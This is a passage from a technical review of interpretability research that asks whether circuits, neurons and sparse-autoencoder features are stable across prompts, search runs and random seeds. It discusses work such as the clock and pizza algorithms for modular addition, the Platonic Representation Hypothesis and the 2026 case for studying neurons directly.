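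Finding no difference would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so the researchers built a positive control, a case they knew had two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of each prompt indicated which rule to follow. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The other required it to look up the answer for the final token in a memorised table, ignoring the tokens in between.

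Seven models learned both rules. Ablations confirmed that in six, copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Makou and colleagues then ran their usual analysis on those six. On a scale from 0 to 1, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches for the same rule. More importantly, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms when they differ this much. It could miss subtler differences because it does not distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

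Earlier studies may have missed such patterns because they used a looser test, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. Many of them kept all the outgoing connections of any component in a circuit, including those the search had rejected. If an attention head feeds 51 later components and the search selects only one of those connections, the looser test leaves all 51 working. Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the connections that appeared in all five conditions. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the looser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where the strict test gave about 12 per cent.

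### Every subset of twelve neurons

Some demonstrations use a group of neurons rather than a circuit of connections. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether the change requires removing all 18 or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

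In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated this with different neurons in three smaller models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires getting from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Twelve neurons were few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

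The outcome measured was the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate one. When the margin falls below zero, the answer flips, from Scar to Simba in the *Lion King* question. Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma, while patching random neurons never did. A few neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

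For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together flipped the answer, such pairs existed for 3 out of 10 in Qwen, 7 out of 10 in Llama and 7 out of 8 in Gemma.

The effects of the neurons roughly added up, which explains the separate groups more simply than two mechanisms for the same answer would. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and 12 is enough for two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, so any two groups must overlap. Separate groups can therefore exist simply because the model was close to giving another answer.

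Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, where the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 questions with a larger margin. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

Yavuz's first experiment gives reason to be cautious about the usual checks. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the two answers by 27 per cent, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same neurons mattered for rephrased and new questions. On this evidence, they looked like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

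But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, the margin barely changed. These neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about any particular capital. Setting them to zero had removed a roughly constant signal that the model needed.

In the two-step experiment, activations from unrelated questions reduced the margin, typically by 85 to 92 per cent. Those neurons were therefore sensitive to the question, but part of the effect came from general disruption rather than information about Simba.

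### What a stability guarantee covers

If circuits change with the prompts, one remedy is to keep only the components that stay the same. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee, using any search method. For image classifiers, it deletes each example with probability 0.6, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if more than 95 per cent of such searches would select it, and stays out if more than 95 per cent would reject it. The method makes no decision about the remaining components, and leaves them out too.

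The guarantee is that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, none of the definite decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. The value of r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p,

rounded down, where τ is the required share of the searches and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Wider guarantees require more deletion. The largest that Anani and colleagues report covers 59 changes, for which each search can use only about 1 per cent of the examples. This is practical only with large sets of examples.

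In GPT-2, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on three tasks with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. For photographs, they averaged 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits, at about half the size. Some of the neurons that the method dropped from the circuit for digital watches responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches.

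A stable circuit may not be the one the network uses. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full classifier was right only 7 per cent of the time, but the certified circuits scored 94 per cent. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The guarantee also applies to only one search method at a time. If ACDC always tested the attention heads in the same order, it might always keep the same one of two interchangeable connections, and the circuit would be stable only because the search order was fixed.

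### Many mechanisms, or one sampled badly?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why the circuits researchers find can vary. One is estimation error, which researchers can reduce with more prompts and repeated searches. The other is that several explanations may fit equally well, often because a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. More data of the same kind does not help with this, but more varied interventions can. If researchers still cannot tell some explanations apart, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

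Both problems appear in these experiments. Swapping prompts changes the circuits partly because of estimation error, while ACDC's results depend on the order in which it tests connections, which suggests that some connections can substitute for one another. Connections can be interchangeable without being separate mechanisms, however, and Makou and colleagues' results fit a single copying computation in which several connections carry much the same signal. Chen and colleagues' circuits also seem less independent than their low overlap implies. So far, the evidence from language models favours one mechanism with some spare connections, with each search finding a different subset of the connections, but it covers only small models and a few simple tasks.

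Researchers rarely state the assumptions that determine whether an experiment can tell these possibilities apart. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) give the example of patching, which supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch does not activate another, normally dormant pathway. They want papers that make causal claims to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false. None of the ten papers they examined most closely had a section that did this. They report the same for a wider set of 30, but that check covered only abstracts and basic details such as title and year, which could hardly reveal whether a paper had such a section.

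Makou and colleagues say that specific evidence of separate pathways would require removing several circuits from the same model. Suppose two circuits for choosing "Mary" share few connections. A researcher could test the model with the connections found only in the first circuit removed, then with those found only in the second removed, and then with both sets removed. If the circuits are independent, the model should still answer correctly after either removal alone but fail after both. Replacing the removed signals with signals from other prompts instead of zeros would avoid the problem in Yavuz's first experiment.

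The model might also pass this test because a backup takes over after damage. To rule that out, the researcher could leave every connection working and give only the first circuit's own connections the signals from a prompt whose answer is "John". The researcher would then do the same with the second circuit. If both circuits help to choose the name in normal operation, each change should move the model's prediction towards "John". If only one change does, the other circuit is at most a backup.

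## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism?

Even if a network has only one mechanism for a behaviour, another network with the same behaviour could have a different one. Researchers test this by training several networks from different random seeds and comparing their internal mechanisms. They understand the results best for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

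### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58, so that 58 + 3 = 2. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles. A 12-hour clock can show two ways of adding with a circle. On the clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. A number at angle A has the coordinates (cos A, sin A).

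The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, so 10 + 3 gives 390 degrees, or 1 o'clock. But the network stores coordinates, not angles, so it has to use an identity such as

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B.

This requires multiplying one input by another, which attention can do.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.68, −0.18), at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute each one.

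This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

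That network had constant attention, which uses the same weights for every input and so cannot multiply. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used the pizza algorithm, while a similar network with ordinary attention used the clock. The pizza algorithm should give the right answer a lower logit when the midpoint is near the centre. The logit should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike in the clock algorithm. On a scale from 0, where the distance between the numbers determines the logit, to 1, where it makes no difference, the network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

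Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the settings or the starting weights could make a network learn a different algorithm. If they are right, even weak universality (the idea that networks converge on the same algorithms) fails on a very simple task.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both networks use the same algorithm. Instead of examining neurons one at a time, they grouped all the first-layer neurons that work with the same circle. Before its ReLU, each of these neurons computes approximately

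cos(A + s) + cos(B + t),

where A and B are the angles of the two numbers, and s and t are fixed shifts that the neuron has learned. If s and t are equal, this is the same as

(cos A + cos B) · cos s − (sin A + sin B) · sin s.

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. So all the neurons in the group respond only to the midpoint, whatever their shifts, and their joint activity forms a flat disc.

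Equal shifts make sense for addition because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were mostly equal or nearly so, with either kind of attention. The researchers then examined two networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group of neurons. The neurons of the supposed clock network also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong's team had considered typical of the pizza mechanism.

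The argument depends on the neurons having this form and on the shifts being equal. When the researchers fed the two numbers into a network side by side, the shifts differed, and the neurons kept all four of cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. Their joint activity then formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality, since the disc is a projection of the torus. That standard is generous, because only the torus keeps the inputs 1 and 7 apart from 2 and 8, so the two kinds of network have different weaknesses.

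Their case is stronger for the two kinds of attention, but a shared disc in the first layer doesn't make the networks alike in every way. With scores of 0.17 and 0.85, the networks still differ greatly in how much the distance between the numbers affects their outputs. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail an algorithm should include.

### The effect of training history

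Networks can also end up different because they learned the same things in a different order. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, with the images in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 training steps.

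Mutlu compared their activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Roughly, CKA measures how similar each network's activations are for different images, then compares the two patterns of similarity. If both networks represent 4s and 9s as similar and 0s as very different from either, CKA will be high. It is 1 when the patterns are identical, even if one network's activations are a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's. Mutlu's difference score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so zero means perfect agreement. Matched pairs averaged 0.139, which corresponds to a CKA of about 0.86.

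It is hard to say whether 0.139 is large, because Mutlu reports no comparison with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different order. Any small change early in training might have a similar effect. But the difference did not fade in five pairs that trained together for 50,000 steps. It was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, although five pairs are too few to show that it grows. The difference also appeared when both stages of early training included all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other.

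The matched networks also behaved differently. After 10,000 steps, the two networks in a pair were wrong on an average of 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of the test images, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent. They would have disagreed on 2.9 per cent if they had never been wrong on the same image, so their mistakes were almost entirely different. The experiment therefore shows that networks with the same accuracy can differ internally, but it doesn't show whether this is also true of networks that behave the same way.

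Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers performed about equally well on both networks, so the difference did not mean that one had learned less about digits. The difference may have lasted because a ReLU neuron stuck at zero gets no training signal. When Mutlu tried a variant of ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative value, the difference after 50,000 steps fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It was lower in all five pairs, but this is again a small sample.

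### Attention heads and neurons

Researchers can check whether individual components recur across separately trained language models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 26 configurations, most of them from 50 seeds each. For each attention head, they recorded how much weight it gave to every earlier token in 100 prompts, then used cosine similarity to find the most similar head in the same layer of another network. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth, before rising again towards the end.

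A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero. The measure also covers only where a head attends, not what information it copies. It could understate stability if a function appears in different layers in different seeds, but when the researchers allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose only slightly.

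Bali and colleagues also found that deeper models had less stable middle layers. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, improved stability, especially in the deeper models, but made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads that write to it, so different sets of heads may add up to much the same result.

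Neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and, for each neuron in the first, found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated best with it. Some correlation is likely by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the best correlation they found that way. If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.8 and its best matches among the mixtures averaged 0.2, its excess correlation was 0.6.

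Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1.23 per cent of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16 per cent in the small one met this standard. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, to text about medicine, or to any token that followed a comma. Others made a group of tokens, such as years, more or less likely as the next token.

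Some patterns recurred even where single neurons did not. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower it became more common at the very end of the network. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, report a similar result for attention heads in four copies of a very small transformer. They measured how each head affected the prediction of different tokens, and plotted tokens with similar profiles close together. Judged by eye, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences appeared in similar places in all four plots.

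The percentage of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the small model, reports 5.71 per cent late in training at the usual threshold of 0.5, 11.33 per cent at 0.4 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6. At the usual threshold, the share had grown from 4.74 per cent early in training, and more than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

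Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons did. They conclude that these few neurons are central to what the model has learned. The largest effects came from the first layer, where damage can disturb every later layer. Some of the disruption may also come from removing a constant signal, as in Yavuz's experiment with capital cities.

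Even when only a low percentage of neurons match, the rest of the network may not be unique to its seed. If one network has separate neurons for French and German, while another has one neuron for both languages and a second for only one of them, a search for matching pairs will miss much of what the networks share. Comparing whole layers can avoid this.

### Agreement up to a rotation

In many transformers, rotating the residual stream doesn't change the outputs if the matrices that connect the layers to it are adjusted to match. Training therefore does little to favour one set of axes. Suppose one network represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The individual coordinates have different meanings in the two networks, but a single rotation turns the first pair of directions into the second. Neuron activations can't be rotated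 as freely, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained transformers differ mainly by a rotation of their activations. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstruction of their activations was worse than guessing the average activation every time. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned one copy's activations with another's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation.

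The rotations were about as large as random ones, so the axes of one copy matched those of another no better than chance. Roeder and colleagues proved that models with identical outputs have linearly related representations in the last layer. McCann's result goes further because it covers earlier layers too, and because a rotation is a much more restricted kind of linear map.

However, good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann also studied a toy transformer that checks whether brackets match. The autoencoder accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in rotated activations from another seed, but also for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations. A high score may therefore show only that the activations have similar averages and correlations.

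A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same pieces of text in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, which is still far below the 1 that identical features would produce. In the toy model, the weights still differed after alignment, and the effects of removing a component from one network and its counterpart from another were only moderately correlated (0.52 to 0.69).

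McCann takes these results to mean that the networks compute the same function and represent it in different coordinates. The results support the more limited conclusion that rotation explains a large part of the difference between seeds but leaves real differences in features and components. Mutlu's image classifiers also support this conclusion, because they differed even when compared with CKA, which ignores rotations. McCann has not tested the idea on models with 10 billion or more parameters.

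### Testing for a shared algorithm

These comparisons measure how similar two networks are, but not how similar they must be to share an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* sets this standard by comparing each network with altered copies of itself. The method can be used even when the algorithm is unknown.

The researchers first make copies of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, so each copy should still use the original's algorithm. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear map between them. The other network should be closer about half the time if both networks use the same algorithm, and almost never if they use different ones.

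The resulting score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is how often a network was closer to its own copy. Each round includes one comparison for each network. With 10 rounds, there are 20 comparisons. If the networks' own copies win 12 of them, congruity is 0.8, and if they win 19, it is 0.1.

To test the method, the researchers built six transformers by hand, so that they knew the algorithm each one used. Each transformer checks whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, each in a different way. The other two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm.

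All 600 networks gave the right answer at least 96 per cent of the time, but the congruity between them varied. It was high between variants of the same transformer, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method thus detected related algorithms as well as identical ones.

The researchers then compared trained language models on the task of predicting that "John gave the drink to" ends with "Mary". Earlier work had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. If a small and a large model use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

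This is the most direct evidence so far that separately trained language models can either share an algorithm or use different ones. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, so their activations could differ even if they used the same algorithm. The method also depends on knowing which components don't matter, and the searches used to identify them often return different circuits. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

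### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest claim of this kind comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues, who proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's idea that people perceive only shadows of a deeper reality.

The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from about a thousand pictures with captions. For each one, the paper compared the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model with the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and measured the share of items that appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest average scores were about 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Chance would produce about 0.01, so the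 agreement is real but modest.

The size of the collection also matters. Among a thousand varied pictures, the closest matches for a photograph of a dog may be the other dogs, while among millions they would be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Two models that give the same matches in the small collection might give different matches in the large one.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence on measures of overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement in nearest neighbours remained. This suggests that models trained on different kinds of data tend to place the same items close together, but not to share the same overall arrangement.

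### What carries over from one network to another

How much of what a researcher learns from one network applies to another depends on whether it concerns weights, components or features. Weights match least, even after researchers correct for reordering, rescaling and rotation. A few components match well, such as first-layer attention heads and neurons for particular letters, but most neurons have no close counterpart, and middle-layer heads match only loosely. A single catalogue of neurons that applies across networks is therefore unlikely, although a catalogue of features might still be possible.

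Geometry is more consistent between separately trained networks. Networks that add numbers arrange them in circles across different random seeds, and rotating one language model's activity aligns much of it with another's. The part that does not align may still affect behaviour, which is suggested by the different mistakes that Mutlu's classifiers make.

Algorithms seem to carry over within a family of models, but less reliably between families. This fits the third position best, since coarser descriptions are more stable. The evidence for shared algorithms is the most limited, because it comes from a few simple tasks, and researchers still disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or one.

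## Are neurons or learned features the stable units?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can say whether a part recurs. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already there in the network. From about 2023, many interpretability researchers preferred features that a second network learns from its activations. In autumn 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons, and others disputed their evidence.

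### Why researchers left neurons

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats and cars, comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project to interpret neurons automatically, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

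*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random learned features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. When the researchers examined 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, which would mean that single neurons show only mixtures of features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons as (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

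### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, h, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number for each feature:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc).

W_enc and b_enc are weights and constants that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. It may be a ReLU, or a rule called TopK that keeps only the k largest numbers. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's number and adds up the results:

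ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (penalty on z),

in which the first term measures how badly the autoencoder copies the activations and the second grows as it uses more features. With TopK, the penalty is unnecessary.

Three features can share two neurons by pointing in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.74), an autoencoder's encoder that measures them along each direction gets about −1, 2 and −1, and a ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then computes 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which recovers the original activations (−1, 1.74). The autoencoder has turned two mixed neurons into three features, one of which is active.

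An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations using only a few features at a time. Its loss doesn't measure whether the network uses those features, and many different dictionaries of features might achieve a low loss.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an autoencoder's dictionary depends on its random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

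Autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent. The proportion of features unique to one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

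Features without a partner were harder to describe on average, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher using only the second autoencoder would have missed the first feature.

The amount of sharing also depended on choices unrelated to the language model. Larger dictionaries and those that allowed more features to be active at once shared less, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and ReLU had reported that more than 90 per cent of features in GPT-2 were shared. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than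 a list of the features that a model really uses.

A larger experiment makes the features look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they measured the fraction of the other 95 that had a feature with a similar decoder direction. The average was about 0.75, but many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

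The difference between 75 and 30 per cent comes partly from the smaller dictionary and model, and perhaps from the looser test, which ignored the encoder. Requiring strict one-to-one pairs had almost no effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared features that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable features did much more damage to the copy of the activations and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned a substring 38.9 per cent of the time, against 11.3 per cent for stable features.

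The unstable features differed in direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they were not just noise. Suppose one dictionary has features in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No feature in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In such a case the space is stable, but the axes learned within it depend on the random seed.

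A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well before its features have stabilised. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. They prove that the feature dictionaries must eventually agree as data grows, but the proof assumes that the best possible dictionary is unique, which is the point in dispute.

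A penalty on large weights can force more agreement. When Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the fraction of strictly shared features in a small language model rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. That figure excludes features that died in training, which were the majority. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size, but they did not test this by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

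### Splitting, and features in untrained networks

The size of the dictionary affects what the features are, as well as how many recur. Feature splitting occurs when several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature in a small one. A feature for cars might become separate features for sports cars, taxis and car parts. Since researchers choose the dictionary's size, they can't use the autoencoder to determine how many features the network has.

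Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general feature detects. Paulo and Belrose describe dictionaries that contain both a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may then not activate on "lion", because the specific one already accounts for the model's activations there. Someone who used the general feature to find every word starting with L would miss "lion" without any warning.

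A more basic doubt is whether the features reflect anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still gave features with plausible automatic descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as an example of a method finding explanations where there is nothing to explain. One likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can pick up patterns that come from the text rather than from training. A readable description is therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned. Agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds is not enough by itself, because both could have picked up the same patterns in the text. Removing features and observing a change in the network's predictions, as Gerasimov and colleagues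 did, gives better evidence.

### The return to neurons

In one sense, neurons avoid the seed problem, because everyone who studies a given network studies the same neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons could be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. If researchers need no more neurons than features to account for a behaviour, they have one less reason to train a dictionary.

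An October 2026 essay by Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the main examples of superposition. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced many researchers to polysemantic neurons, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

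The essay gives a similar explanation for the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer were easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by up to a factor of 300, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, one would expect the small networks to mix unrelated things in the same neuron instead.

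Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated.

For language models, the main estimate is about poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Most recent models use gated neurons, which compute a gate g and a value u from their input. The activation is roughly g times u when g is positive and close to zero when g is negative. With g = 3, a common version gives 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −4 and u = 2, it gives only −0.14. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that when a neuron is strongly active, its two poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input. Analysing the poles together can therefore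 make a neuron seem to have two unrelated meanings when each pole has one.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or three, depending on the threshold.

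### Silencing weak neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire published in November, is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2 nats, for example, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the typical probability of the right token would fall by about 6 per cent.

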